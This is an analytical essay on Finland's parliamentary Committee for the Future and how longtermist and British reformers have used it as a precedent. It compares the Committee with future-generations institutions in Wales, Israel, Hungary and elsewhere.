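# Finland's Committee for the Future as a precedent in longtermist proposals for representing future generations

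## What is Finland's Committee for the Future, and why do longtermists look for such bodies?

The Committee for the Future is a permanent committee of 17 MPs in the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament. It studies issues that extend well beyond the next election. In each four-year term, the government must submit a report on the future, and the Committee drafts parliament's reply. Parliament first set up the Committee in 1993, and it has outlived younger bodies with similar aims in Israel and Hungary. Its longevity is a large part of its appeal to people who want governments to give weight to future generations.

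### Why governments look only a few years ahead

Longtermists start from a complaint about political short-termism, the tendency of governments to favour near-term results over larger long-term ones. In a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill say that most elected officials look two to five years ahead. Cost estimates for new laws rarely extend beyond a decade. John and MacAskill divide the causes of short-termism into epistemic, motivational and institutional ones.

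The epistemic causes concern what politicians know. Distant effects are uncertain, so even a conscientious minister has some reason to give them less weight, though better information would weaken that reason. Other errors are harder to defend. John and MacAskill suggest that when Covid-19 appeared, decision-makers may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS, the coronavirus outbreaks they remembered, when they could have forecast its course from its own rate of spread and fatality rate.

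Even a well-informed politician may not be motivated enough to act for future generations. People tend to value a benefit less simply because it comes later. They also favour their friends, family and community, none of which includes people who will be born in 2150.

There is also an institutional cause, which affects even politicians who know and care about long-term effects. Elections reward them for providing benefits that voters can see before polling day and for delaying the costs until after it. Short budget windows make this delay easier, because a cost that falls outside the window does not count against anyone.

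None of this requires an unusual moral theory. In the same volume, the astronomer Martin Rees bases his argument on children alive today who may live to see 2100. Longtermism goes further, holding that improving the long-run future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. John and MacAskill estimate that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead, and future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If each of them has the same moral value as a person alive now, a government that looks only five years ahead is ignoring nearly everyone its decisions could affect.

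Much of the longtermist interest in government concerns existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear weapons are a familiar source of such risk. Governments with a short-term bias tend to neglect these risks because there are no past human extinctions to learn from, most of the people who would lose out do not exist yet, and a minister who prevents a catastrophe has nothing to show voters afterwards. Longtermists therefore look for public bodies that could correct this bias from inside the state. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has existed for more than thirty years, is one candidate.

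### From temporary committee to permanent one

In *Democratic Governance for the Future*, an atlas of future-focused institutions written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Rose and Hoffmann (2026) trace the committee's origins to the Finnish Society for Futures Studies, which Professor Pentti Malaska founded in 1980. From the mid-1980s, several attempts to give foresight (the organised study of possible futures) a formal place in parliament and government failed. The idea gained support after the Soviet Union collapsed and the Finnish economy went into a severe crisis.

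In 1992 parliament passed a resolution requiring the government to submit a Report on the Future. The government delivered the first report, on Finland's position in the world, in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to respond to it. Parliament did the same for the second report in 1996. The Committee took on technology assessment in 1998. In 2000, seven years after the first temporary committee, a cross-party majority made the Committee permanent and wrote it into parliament's rules of procedure.

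MPs themselves pushed for the Committee. The Finnish entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled by EPTA, a European network of technology-assessment bodies, calls this remarkable, given how hard it was to give a standing committee such a role. The Committee is permanent and has the same formal status as the other standing committees.

It also gets its members the same way other committees do. Every committee's composition reflects the relative strengths of the parliamentary groups, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committees* page, and in practice the groups divide the seats and appoint their own members. Ministers do not sit on committees. EPTA describes the Committee's members as coming from all parties. The Parliament of Finland's leaflet *Committee for the Future* (2018) lists 17 members from nine groups: five from the Centre Party, three each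 from the Social Democrats and the National Coalition Party, and one from each of the other six. The six single members included Stefan Wallin of the Swedish group, who was the chair, and Anna Kontula of the Left Alliance, who chairs the Committee in 2026.

Most Finnish parliamentary committees have a ministry as their counterpart, but the Committee for the Future has the Prime Minister, because its central task begins with a document from the Prime Minister's Office.

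### How a Report on the Future moves through parliament

Each government submits a Report on the Future at least once in its term. Earlier reports each covered one large theme: climate and energy policy in 2009, wellbeing and sustainable growth in 2013, and the disruption of work in 2018. The report now has two parts. Civil servants from all the ministries write a broad analysis of trends and scenarios, and the government writes a more focused and political part with outside experts.

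In the latest round, the Finnish Government issued *Part 1 of the Government Report on the Future* (2025) on 18 September 2025, with four scenarios for the world up to 2045, ranging from "A World of Cooperation" to "A Crumbling World". Prime Minister Petteri Orpo opened the plenary debate on 21 October. According to the Parliament of Finland's minutes, *Framtidsredogörelse, del 1* (2025), the Speaker's Council proposed sending the report to the Committee and giving the other committees until 1 March 2026 to submit opinions. Parliament asked all sixteen of the other committees, from defence to agriculture, for opinions.

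The Committee then heard experts in two stages, Kontula told the plenary in a 2026 debate published by the Parliament of Finland. After the hearings it drafted a report with proposed resolutions, which went back to the full chamber, and Parliament adopted a position on that basis. One of Parliament's demands is that the government keep producing two reports a term but change their order and timing, so that the broad analysis is ready about a year before an election (Parliament of Finland, *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa*, 2026).

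Resolutions that the Committee proposes have no force unless parliament passes them. If it does, Rose and Hoffmann explain, they formally bind the government, which then reports every year on what it has done about them. However, parliament's reply usually arrives late in the term, leaving the government that receives it little time to act.

### The Committee's own projects

The Committee's main formal duty is its reply to the government, but it spends most of its effort on projects it chooses itself, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page. It gives opinions to other committees on the budget and on government reports. Since 2017 it has also handled the government's report on Agenda 2030, the United Nations programme for sustainable development. The rest of its work is researching the future, studying methods for doing so, and assessing new technology and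 its effects on society. The Committee has published on genetic engineering, on Russia as a neighbour and on an experiment in crowdsourcing a law on off-road traffic.

In 2025 the Committee published *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, an AI-assisted study of how such machines could affect society. The study uses the Radical Technology Inquirer, a method the Committee has applied in several projects. *Finnish National Foresight Process and Practices for Evidence-Based Decision Making* (Heinonen, 2023) describes how the method works. Volunteers in a Facebook group of more than 2,000 members collect evidence of emerging technologies. Analysts then ask how, over twenty years or more, each technology might change whole areas of life, such as how people travel or get their food, and not just one industry. *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study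 for the Committee, applies the method to a hundred anticipated technologies in twelve groups.

The Committee works on a small scale. It has four permanent civil servants, two of whom also hold posts at the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku, and a research budget of about €70,000 a year on top of salaries. A network of outside experts does much of the work.

### What the Committee cannot do

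An ordinary Finnish committee spends much of its time on bills. It hears witnesses, goes through the text section by section and recommends that parliament approve, amend or reject it. The Committee for the Future "does not usually discuss legislative resolutions", according to parliament's leaflet. It can comment on a matter before another committee, either on request or when it wishes, according to a summary of its tasks by the Parliament of Finland (2019), but the other committee writes the report on the bill. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Committee for the Future, Finnish Parliament* (2014) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the Committee has no involvement in legislative proposals or scrutiny. The Committee's distance from legislation is partly deliberate, since routinely taking on legal matters would make it lose its character as a think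 tank, according to the Finnish entry in EPTA's table.

The Committee also cannot stop or delay a law. Finnish committees make recommendations, and the plenary decides. Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, who served from 2001 to 2006, had more power because he could take as long as he needed to assess a bill, which Rose and Hoffmann liken to a suspensive veto. The Finnish rules give the Committee no comparable power.

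The Committee has no role in citizens' complaints either. *Valiokuntaopas 2023* (2023), the Parliament of Finland's official guide to committee work, lists all the Committee's responsibilities, and complaints are not among them. Finns can complain about a public authority to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, whose reports go to the Constitutional Law Committee. Unlike the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, the Committee for the Future does not review the conduct of public bodies.

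Another limit is that the Committee cannot put its studies before the whole chamber on its own initiative, although it can choose what to study. Parliament's own page calls this power to set its agenda one of the pillars of the Committee's strength. The audit committee and the intelligence oversight committee both have the right to bring matters to the chamber. In June 2026 the Committee's secretariat asked the Speaker's Council for the same right in a memo, *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (2026), or "the Committee for the Future's right of initiative". By the secretariat's count, the plenary takes up the Committee's business only six times in an electoral term, with two debates on the Agenda 2030 report and two on each of the two parts of the Report on the Future. A study on another subject, such as humanoid robots, gets no such debate unless somebody else finds a way to bring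 it to the plenary.

### Studying the future and representing future people

A body can study the future without representing future generations. A scenario for 2045 can be useful to people alive today, such as defence planners, exporters and taxpayers who hope to draw a pension by then. To represent people not yet born, a body would need the job of examining how present decisions will affect them and arguing for their interests when these conflict with the wishes of the living.

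John and MacAskill propose separate institutions for these two jobs. One is a research institute inside government that would track long-term trends and analyse the likely effects of policy. The other is a "futures assembly", a permanent panel of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens. Unlike the institute, the assembly would have an explicit mandate to represent the interests of future generations, but its advice would not bind the government and it would have no power to block anything.

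Judging by its official duties, the Committee is closest to the research institute. The Parliament of Finland's guide lists its areas of responsibility as the government's Report on the Future, the factors and models of future development, sustainable development, futures research and its methods, and the assessment of technology and its social effects. The guide does not require the Committee to represent future generations or defend their interests.

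The Committee's remit does include some interest in future generations, because sustainable development is usually defined as meeting present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. Paula Tiihonen, who used to run the Committee's office, has said that parliament created it to discuss future problems and visions, including the rights and responsibilities of future generations. But discussing future generations is much less than having a duty to act on their behalf. Heinonen, who admires the Finnish system and knows it from the inside, still described including future generations as its "most recent challenge" in 2023, thirty years after the first report.

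The Committee is also an odd research institute. John and MacAskill want theirs to be independent of the election cycle, if possible with researchers whom politicians have not chosen, but the Committee's members are themselves politicians. That may help the research reach people who vote on laws, and it partly addresses the first of the three causes of short-termism, the lack of knowledge. It does not change the electoral incentive, since all 17 members need votes from people alive today to keep their seats.

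## What do existential-risk researchers argue from the Finnish example?

Existential-risk researchers mostly mention Finland as one item in a list. One such list is in *Existential Risk* (2017), a report by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford-based research group, on what the international community could do about these risks. Finland's foreign ministry funded the project and hosted some of its workshop discussions in Helsinki. More than 50 researchers and policy-makers helped narrow over 100 proposals to three: rules for geoengineering research, international planning for engineered pandemics, and more international attention to existential risk. The report suggests five ways to get that attention, including political representation for future generations.

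Existential-risk researchers argue that ministers might take existential risks more seriously if someone in government had the job of speaking for future people, who gain most from reducing those risks. The Global Priorities Project gives four national examples: a ministerial post in Sweden, a committee of parliamentarians in Finland, a commissioner in Wales and a constitutional commitment in Japan. It says that in these cases some kind of office evaluates how other departments affect future generations and argues for policies that respect their interests. That description fits the Welsh commissioner much better than the Finnish Committee, which has neither duty.

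All of these arrangements could fail, according to the same passage. Other politicians can easily ignore a weak body's advice. A body without enough money or security clearance cannot keep up with what the government is doing, which is a fair worry about a committee as small as Finland's. Other departments might stop thinking about the future because somebody else now has that job, so future generations could get less attention than before. A commissioner might also concentrate on pollution or cultural heritage, which are less neglected than human extinction. The Global Priorities Project found little evidence on whether such institutions work. Few countries have tried them, and those countries differ from others in many ways.

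### Six institutions and three tests

The most detailed use of the Finnish example in this literature is in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018), which compares six institutions to see what British politicians could learn from them. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan had presented the paper in 2016 at a conference of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. It reappeared under the same title in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, where they note that British parliamentarians had by then acted on their first recommendation (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024).

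They judge the six institutions by three tests. The most important is whether an institution makes today's decision-makers consider later generations, although they admit that this is vague because the institutions have such different powers. They also ask whether it gets politicians and the public talking about the issue, and how long it lasts, since such bodies tend to face a threat to their existence within a few years, usually within one election cycle.

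The table gives the six cases as Jones and colleagues describe them.

| Institution | Years | Position | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Committee of MPs | Research and advice |
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Organ of parliament, led by a commissioner | Proposing bills; an effective veto |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005– | Company at arm's length from parliament | Research, advice and education |
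| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Independent office, elected by parliament | Investigating complaints; legal enforcement |
| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Prime Minister's Office | Research, advice and education |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Independent office | Research, advice and recommendations described as binding |

Jones and colleagues say that Finland's Committee for the Future "appears to have had substantial impact", and it has lasted longer than comparable institutions. They credit its survival partly to the cross-party and public support it had at the start, in a country with an established tradition of futures studies. They also think its powers are about right, enough to make a difference but not enough to provoke a serious challenge to its status. It largely sets its own agenda. Because its members are MPs,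 they can intervene informally in other parliamentary business, and their findings carry political weight.

Israel's commissioner had far more formal power. He could give opinions on bills in twelve policy areas, from the environment to technology, and propose bills of his own. He could also delay bills, which Jones and colleagues call an effective veto. A council of scientists, intellectuals, clergy and other public figures advised him. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, gave the commission a five-year mandate and appointed nobody to succeed the first commissioner, apparently to save money. Knesset members also complained that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work".

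In Hungary the commissioner's main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The office investigated citizens' complaints, and many investigations led to court. It handled more than 200 substantive cases a year and could call for an end to environmentally damaging activity, backed by the police and other enforcement bodies. Then the right-wing Fidesz party came to power and drafted a new constitution, which merged Hungary's four specialist commissioners into one post. The role for future generations lost most of its powers and much of its budget. Jones and colleagues think it likely that the commissioner's interventions against private and government interests had built up pressure to weaken the office.

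They conclude that politicians tend to reject institutions that get too much power too early. A British body should therefore begin without substantive powers.

### Other explanations for survival

Six cases are too few to show that the Finnish Committee survived because its powers are modest, since the institutions differ in other ways that would explain the same pattern. One difference is whether politicians are involved. The two institutions that ended, Israel's and Hungary's, kept politicians out. Israel's commissioner could not have been active in politics in the previous two years, and Hungary's could not have held office or belonged to a party in the previous four. By contrast, Finland's Committee consists of MPs, Scotland's forum has members of the Scottish Parliament on its board, and Singapore's centre sits in the Prime Minister's Office. Finnish MPs who abolished the Committee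 would be giving up seats that their own parties fill, whatever the Committee's powers.

Founding support does not distinguish the cases well either. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that Hungary's commissioner also began with support from civil society and from across the political spectrum. They suggest that the office may have lacked wider public support later, when it needed it. If so, the Finnish Committee was protected by continuing support, and evidence of cross-party agreement in 1993 does not show that the Committee had such support in later years.

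There are local causes too. Hungary's new constitution also ended the separate posts of three commissioners for other subjects, so hostility to this one office cannot fully explain the change. One party has governed Singapore for half a century, and Jones and colleagues themselves doubt that the country's centre would transfer easily to Britain. They considered the Welsh office, the only surviving one with stronger powers, too new to assess.

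Weak institutions also get abolished. The same paper describes Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which analysed government departments' plans and often disagreed with government policy. It had no veto and could not take anyone to court, yet the government abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues note that it had no independent basis in law, and suspect that it was abolished partly because of its criticism. If they are right, what an institution says about the government may affect its survival as much as its formal powers do.

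The Knesset members' complaint is still direct evidence that a strong power can make enemies, and it would be unwise to ignore it when designing a new institution. But because the complaint is about Israel, it doesn't show which features of the Finnish Committee helped it survive. Survival alone is also not much of a success for future generations, since a committee could last a long time by never inconveniencing ministers.

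### How much impact did the Finnish Committee have?

The Committee would be a much better precedent if it has changed government policy as well as survived. Jones and colleagues give two reasons to think it has: it has shown that it can set parliament's agenda, and governments have tended to adopt its responses to their reports. For both, they cite a 2004 review that they credit to the Association of Secretaries General of Parliaments, an international body of senior parliamentary officials, without naming an individual writer. A 2006 article by Brian Groombridge in *The Political Quarterly* supports their explanation of the Committee's success, which includes its cross-party backing and its integration into parliament's work.

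This is thin support for a claim about a committee that was already 25 years old when the paper appeared, since in 2004 the Committee had been permanent for only four years. An association of parliamentary officials may describe procedure accurately, but it is not an outside evaluator of parliaments. Even if governments did adopt the Committee's responses, that does not show that the responses changed their decisions, since a government can accept a resolution in favor of what it already planned to do.

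Oras Tynkkynen, a Finnish MP and then the Committee's vice-chair, was more doubtful. In *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, a post for the Oxford Martin School's blog, he says that members from eight parties had reached unanimous conclusions and that the Committee had taught a generation of politicians to think about the future, including a former prime minister who had once chaired it. But he calls impact and effectiveness its biggest challenge, and asks whether it adds anything or duplicates work done elsewhere.

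Tynkkynen also reports that some MPs regard the Committee as second tier and that most Finns do not know what it does. This counts against the argument that public support keeps the Committee alive, and suggests that it does poorly on the test of public dialogue. He is giving his own impression and offers no survey, but as a vice-chair he has little reason to understate his committee's importance.

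### What Jones and colleagues recommend for Britain

Jones and colleagues start with a small step, an All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on future generations, which would be an informal group of British parliamentarians from several parties. They suggest that an outside organisation such as CSER could support it, much as the Finland Futures Research Centre works with the Finnish Committee. They also want the explanatory notes to government bills to describe long-term risks, and futures research institutes to form an expert panel that advises government. They argue that if Parliament passes a British Bill of Rights, the bill should include the rights of later generations, and that civil society should build cross-party support for all these measures.

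The largest proposal, intended for later, is a joint committee on future generations, with members from both Houses of Parliament. The paper's summary calls it a select committee, which would normally belong to one House, but the detailed recommendation is clearly for a joint one. The committee would check every government bill against the rights and interests of future generations and investigate whether departments consider those interests. Jones and colleagues model it on Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which already checks every government bill for compatibility with human rights.

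Finland's Committee does neither job. Like the proposed committee, it is a formal body on which parliamentarians consider the long term, so it is evidence that such a committee may survive, but not that one would survive if it repeatedly told ministers that their bills harmed future people. Tynkkynen writes that nobody ever intended the Committee to scrutinise legislation, but he asks who will do so for future generations "if a futures committee does not review bills".

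Jones and colleagues also want any new institution to have an explicit mandate on existential risks from technology, but their paper contradicts itself on Finland. Its section on the Finnish Committee says that the Committee must cover the effects of technological development on society, yet the recommendation says that only Israel's institution had a mandate on technological risk and that the others considered only environmental risks. One could defend part of this by distinguishing technology's effects from its dangers. The explanatory notes to the Israeli law did mention possible harm from genetic engineering, which Jones and colleagues call the closest any of the six institutions came to existential risk. But the Finnish Committee has long assessed technology, including genetic engineering, so it did not confine itself to the environment. The paper leaves out one of the more relevant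 facts about Finland for readers worried about engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence.

Jones and colleagues reject stronger proposals, such as the philosopher Rupert Read's idea for a third house of Parliament, in which randomly chosen "guardians" could veto laws that threatened the basic needs of future people. They think it would not work, because institutions with vetoes have not lasted.

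They acknowledge that this creates a dilemma. Protecting future generations requires changes so large that only a strong institution could bring them about, but politicians abolish strong institutions, and the institutions they tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone. The researchers choose what is politically feasible, on the grounds that "a small step forward is better than no step at all", and hope that more radical change can follow.

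A small step such as creating a weak body could do harm if, as the Global Priorities Project worries, it gives everyone else an excuse to stop thinking about the future. Neither publication offers evidence on whether this has happened in Finland. Finnish procedure offers some protection, because parliament also asked its other committees for opinions on the latest Report on the Future, so they could not leave the subject entirely to the Committee for the Future. But those committees could give an opinion once or twice a parliamentary term and still ignore the long-term future the rest of the time.

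### Longtermist reform without the Finnish example

John and MacAskill wrote their chapter in Cargill and John's collection after the CSER paper, which their endnotes cite for Singapore and for the failures in Hungary and Israel. The chapter doesn't mention Finland, even in its endnotes. John and MacAskill give no reason for the omission, but a committee of politicians is a poor match for the independent research institute they want.

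John and MacAskill draw their evidence for such an institute from other countries. They say Singapore's centre has been influential in the civil service. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, produced 750 studies, and 91 per cent of congressional staff surveyed in 1990 found its reports useful or very useful. One analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. To support their proposal for a futures assembly of randomly chosen citizens, John and MacAskill cite Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016, whose deliberations led to a referendum on the constitutional ban on abortion and shaped the country's climate plan.

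They also propose requiring legislators to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The penalty for a harmful bill could be embarrassment or a payment to insure against the expected damage. The most radical proposal is an upper house that would be devoted entirely to future generations and would have to consent to every law. Many of its members would be randomly selected citizens. Their pensions would depend on how well things had turned out decades later, to give them a personal reason to care.

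John and MacAskill would start with the milder reforms because governments could introduce them now and later governments would be less likely to repeal them. The upper house could come after decades of preparation. Their evidence about repeal comes from Hungary and Israel, but they rely on Jones and colleagues for both cases, so the agreement between the two papers adds little independent evidence that modest institutions last longer. Their own American example counts against this, since Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it only gave advice.

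The physicist Jess Riedel criticised the proposals in 2020 as naive about public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians, officials and interest groups as people pursuing their own ends. He asked what would stop vested interests from capturing the research institutes, and why members of a citizens' assembly would serve future people when nobody could enforce that duty. He also thought opponents might use posterity impact statements to delay projects for their own short-term reasons, as they have with environmental impact statements. Forecasts about the distant future would be even harder to check than environmental ones.

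John replied that professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and that frequent changes of leadership could make capture harder. He accepted that the assembly had no special mechanism for making its members care about future people. It would rely on the concern most people already have and remove the electoral and party pressures that interfere with that concern. He had the most trouble with the impact statements. He suggested that an independent body could write them, but remained unsure how to prevent obstruction.

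Riedel's criticism gives another reason to be careful about granting such a committee power. Lobbyists would have reason to capture a committee that could delay bills, but presumably have less to gain from one that mainly publishes studies. The Finnish Committee's weakness may have helped it stay independent of lobbyists as well as survive, though nobody in this debate has tested that.

Other longtermist surveys make little use of Finland. John (2019), in *Institutions for future generations*, listed 33 possible reforms. The entry on parliamentary committees names no country and describes a much stronger body than Finland's, one that could introduce legislation and might even have a veto. In the *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, Aidan Goth and Matt Lerner count "future-focused government bodies" in Finland, Singapore and the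 United Kingdom among recent successes in giving future generations political inclusion. If they mean the Committee, it was not recent when they wrote in 2022. They also argue that donors should consider working in small, well-run countries, where reform may be easier and from which good policies might spread, but they do not examine whether other countries have copied Finland's Committee.

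## How has the Finnish example been used in Wales and at Westminster?

British politicians took an interest in Finland's Committee before longtermists did. In 2004 the Scottish Parliament held a conference on whether to set up a similar committee (Anderson, *Protecting the interests of future generations*, 2018). The Parliament decided against one, but the discussion led to Scotland's Futures Forum. *Parliament and the Future* (Groombridge, 2006) presented the Committee to British readers as something to learn from.

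Westminster has neither a committee of MPs like Finland's nor a commissioner like the one in Wales, an official outside parliament who checks whether public bodies are planning ahead. Campaigners have asked for both.

### What the Welsh Act requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires the main public bodies in Wales, including ministers, local councils, health boards and some larger town councils, to set objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven long-term well-being goals. Because the goals are in law, they stay the same when the government changes. Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, explained the system to MPs in March 2024, in evidence published as the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Scrutiny of Strategic Thinking in Government* (2024).

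The bodies must also show that they follow five "ways of working": considering long-term effects, trying to prevent problems, looking at how progress on one goal affects the others, collaborating, and involving citizens. These duties apply to budgets, procurement and workforce planning as well as to policy.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises public bodies and can review them under section 20 of the Act. Howe said that in such a review the Commissioner can go into an organisation and "almost audit" whether it makes long-term thinking possible. The office used this power in its *Section 20 Review* (2026) of Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy).

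Jones and colleagues describe the Commissioner's recommendations as binding, which is too strong. Under section 22 of the Act, a public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation from a section 20 review, unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or decides on a different course of action. Either way, it must publish its response. Howe similarly told MPs that a commissioner "could not force the Minister to change their mind" but could require a public explanation.

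A duty to comply or explain depends on people noticing the explanation, and it achieves little if a minister can give a poor reason without embarrassment. Howe said that a law can require things of a system, but that whether the system changes its culture or pays lip service is a different matter.

The Commissioner can also speak out. In November 2026 Derek Walker, who now holds the post, called on the Welsh Government to pause approvals of new AI data centres until there are national guidance and safeguards (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, 2026). He has no power to impose a pause himself. A countryside charity, CPRW, soon backed his call (Shipton, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, 2026). In September Labour's Andy Burnham had already said he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and that data centres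 could be a "magnet" for investment (James, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*, 2026).

Finland's Committee seems unlikely to make a similar demand. It could study data centres, but its members belong to parties that may disagree about them, and its role does not include telling ministers to stop approving them. The Welsh example also gives some support to the Global Priorities Project's worry that a commissioner might concentrate on problems that are less neglected than human extinction. CPRW wants the pause to last until somebody has fully assessed the data centres' collective environmental impact, which matters to future generations but is far from being an existential risk.

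### A committee or a commissioner?

The two models differ most in whom they can question and who has to answer.

| | Finland's Committee for the Future | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Parliament's rules of procedure | An Act passed in 2015 |
| Who does the work | 17 MPs, whom their party groups appoint | One official with an office, whom Welsh ministers appoint |
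| Who must respond | The government, once parliament has passed a resolution | A public body that receives a recommendation from a section 20 review |
| Power to review | Can study most long-term subjects, but does not review public bodies | Can review how far a public body takes account of the long term |
| Power to stop a decision | None | None |

Neither the Finnish Committee nor the Welsh Commissioner is fully independent. The parties in the Finnish government have seats on the Committee that is supposed to question the government's view of the future. The Welsh Commissioner belongs to no parliamentary group, but monitors, among others, the ministers who appoint the Commissioner and fund the office.

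Howe told MPs that a select committee can ask how a budget allows for the long term, or whether a department looked at future trends before settling a policy. It has more trouble finding out what happens inside the department, such as a minister demanding a new policy within six months to have something to announce. A commissioner with a right to review the organisation may find that out. She was describing the advantages of her own former office, but the point is plausible, since committees mostly rely on what witnesses choose to tell them.

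A parliament and a commissioner can also work together. Every year, members of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, take evidence from the Future Generations Commissioner on whether the budget meets the requirements of the Well-being of Future Generations Act, and they use that evidence in their own reports. Finnish MPs have no equivalent official to call on.

Anderson recommends both models for the United Kingdom, with a House of Lords committee for future generations and a UK commissioner. He doubts that the commissioner should enforce future people's rights in court, because those rights are much vaguer than, say, a right to equal pay. A court might be able to enforce a duty to consider future generations, but it would struggle to decide what they are owed. This is a reason to require public bodies to show how they made a decision, much as the Welsh system does, rather than to create legal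 rights.

He also doubts that the Finnish model would transfer easily. Finland's parliament has a single chamber, no party has won a majority since independence, and coalition government has given MPs long practice in working across party lines. Committees normally meet in private, so members have less reason to perform for an audience. If the Committee's success depends on these conditions, a British copy might do worse. Anderson adds that an institution built on cross-party agreement may survive only by avoiding questions that divide the parties, such as how far the state should intervene in markets, even though those questions also have large effects on future generations.

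### Finland's small part in the Welsh debate

Wales could have arrived at the idea for its Act without Finland's example. The 1998 law that created the Welsh assembly already required the assembly to make a scheme for promoting sustainable development and to report on it each year. A 2014 public consultation, "The Wales We Want", involved more than 5,000 people and informed the new Act, according to The Good Lobby's *Lessons from the Welsh intergenerational fairness strategy*. Wales also had commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, so one for future generations fitted in easily.

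Outside authors make most of the comparisons between the two countries. Anderson and Jones and colleagues compare them with British reform in mind, and *Foresight, insight and oversight*, a study of how New Zealand's parliament scrutinises long-term governance, covers both in a chapter on overseas models. When MPs asked Howe in 2024 what Britain could learn from other countries, she named Scotland, Kenya, Australia and Norway, and said the Welsh model was probably still the most comprehensive. Finland came up only when Angus Brendan MacNeil, a Scottish MP, raised it.

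MacNeil said, incorrectly, that Finland produces an annual report on the future, and asked how Westminster could produce one. Howe called the report "incredibly useful" but warned against leaving the long term to one committee. She wanted the health committee, for example, to use the future committee's work when questioning the health secretary. MacNeil also asked what criticism the process had received within Finland. He got no answer, although Tynkkynen had already published some criticism.

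Wales is now debating its own future generations law. A Senedd committee has reviewed the Act's first decade, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations Discussion Paper* (2026) supports the call for a formal review of it. The Commissioner argues that the Act must change to deal with problems such as climate change, persistent inequality and pressure on public services, and that it will need political will and practical implementation. For British reformers, Wales is therefore better understood as a rival to the Finnish model than as an adaptation of it.

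### The parliamentary group that existential-risk researchers supported

The longtermist contribution at Westminster began with the smallest step that Jones and colleagues recommended, an all-party parliamentary group (APPG). The APPG for Future Generations was established in October 2017 with support from CSER, according to its *Aims*. It launched publicly in January 2018, with the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and a secretariat at CSER (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *All parties for tomorrow*, 2018). The group planned talks, round tables and briefings on catastrophic risks, and wanted to give parties a place to discuss short-termism together.

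The proposers had compared CSER's role to that of the Finland Futures Research Centre. The comparison is fair on expertise, since politicians in both countries could call on a university centre for research they had neither the time nor the training to do. But the Finnish centre and the Committee began at almost the same time and with the same purpose, which EPTA describes as developing a national foresight system. CSER, by contrast, had a particular interest in existential risk and helped set up a parliamentary group to bring it to politicians' attention.

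The formal difference between Finland's Committee and an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is larger. The Committee has its own staff and responds to a government report, whereas ministers don't have to reply to an APPG. An APPG can still bring interested politicians together and persuade them to use whatever powers they have elsewhere.

The group's supporters say it did this cheaply. Sam Hilton, one of its coordinators, wrote a chapter about it in Cargill and John's collection, with a title about how a little funding goes a long way. According to the editors' summary, the group had the equivalent of one full-time employee for one year. With that staffing, it supported the creation of a bill by Lord Bird, began an inquiry into longtermism in policymaking, pushed Parliament to set up a select committee on risk, and grew to 75 parliamentarians, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses.

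This is an insider's account in a book for philanthropists, and it is hard to tell how much would have happened anyway. The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and planning in 2020, but only for one inquiry, and the pandemic had given peers an obvious reason to want it. Still, even a share of the credit would be a good return on one salary. The achievements are mostly parliamentary, such as bills, inquiries and members, and do not show that the government made a different decision about the long term.

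In March 2026, campaigners for a new parliamentary committee listed "establishing an APPG" among the next steps for sympathetic parliamentarians, which suggests that the original group was no longer active. If so, it lasted a much shorter time than the Finnish Committee, even though it had no powers that could have made it enemies. Informal groups depend on a few keen members and a secretariat, and may disappear without anyone deciding to abolish them.

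### Lord Bird's bill

John Bird, a crossbench peer, co-founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell. In his chapter for Cargill and John, he starts his case for future generations from the failures of the British welfare state. He wants governments to examine the long-term effects of every law before they pass it. The APPG backed his "Today for Tomorrow" campaign, which asked politicians to sign a pledge to future generations.

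Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill drew mainly on Wales. It would have required public bodies to pursue well-being goals and publish assessments of how their plans would affect future generations, and it would have created an independent commissioner for the whole United Kingdom to examine those bodies. But it also provided for a Joint Parliamentary Committee on Future Generations, like the one Jones and colleagues had proposed. The committee would have followed up the commissioner's findings, much as Senedd committees do in Wales.

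Bird introduced the bill more than once, but it never became law. It was a private member's bill, so it had little chance without government support.

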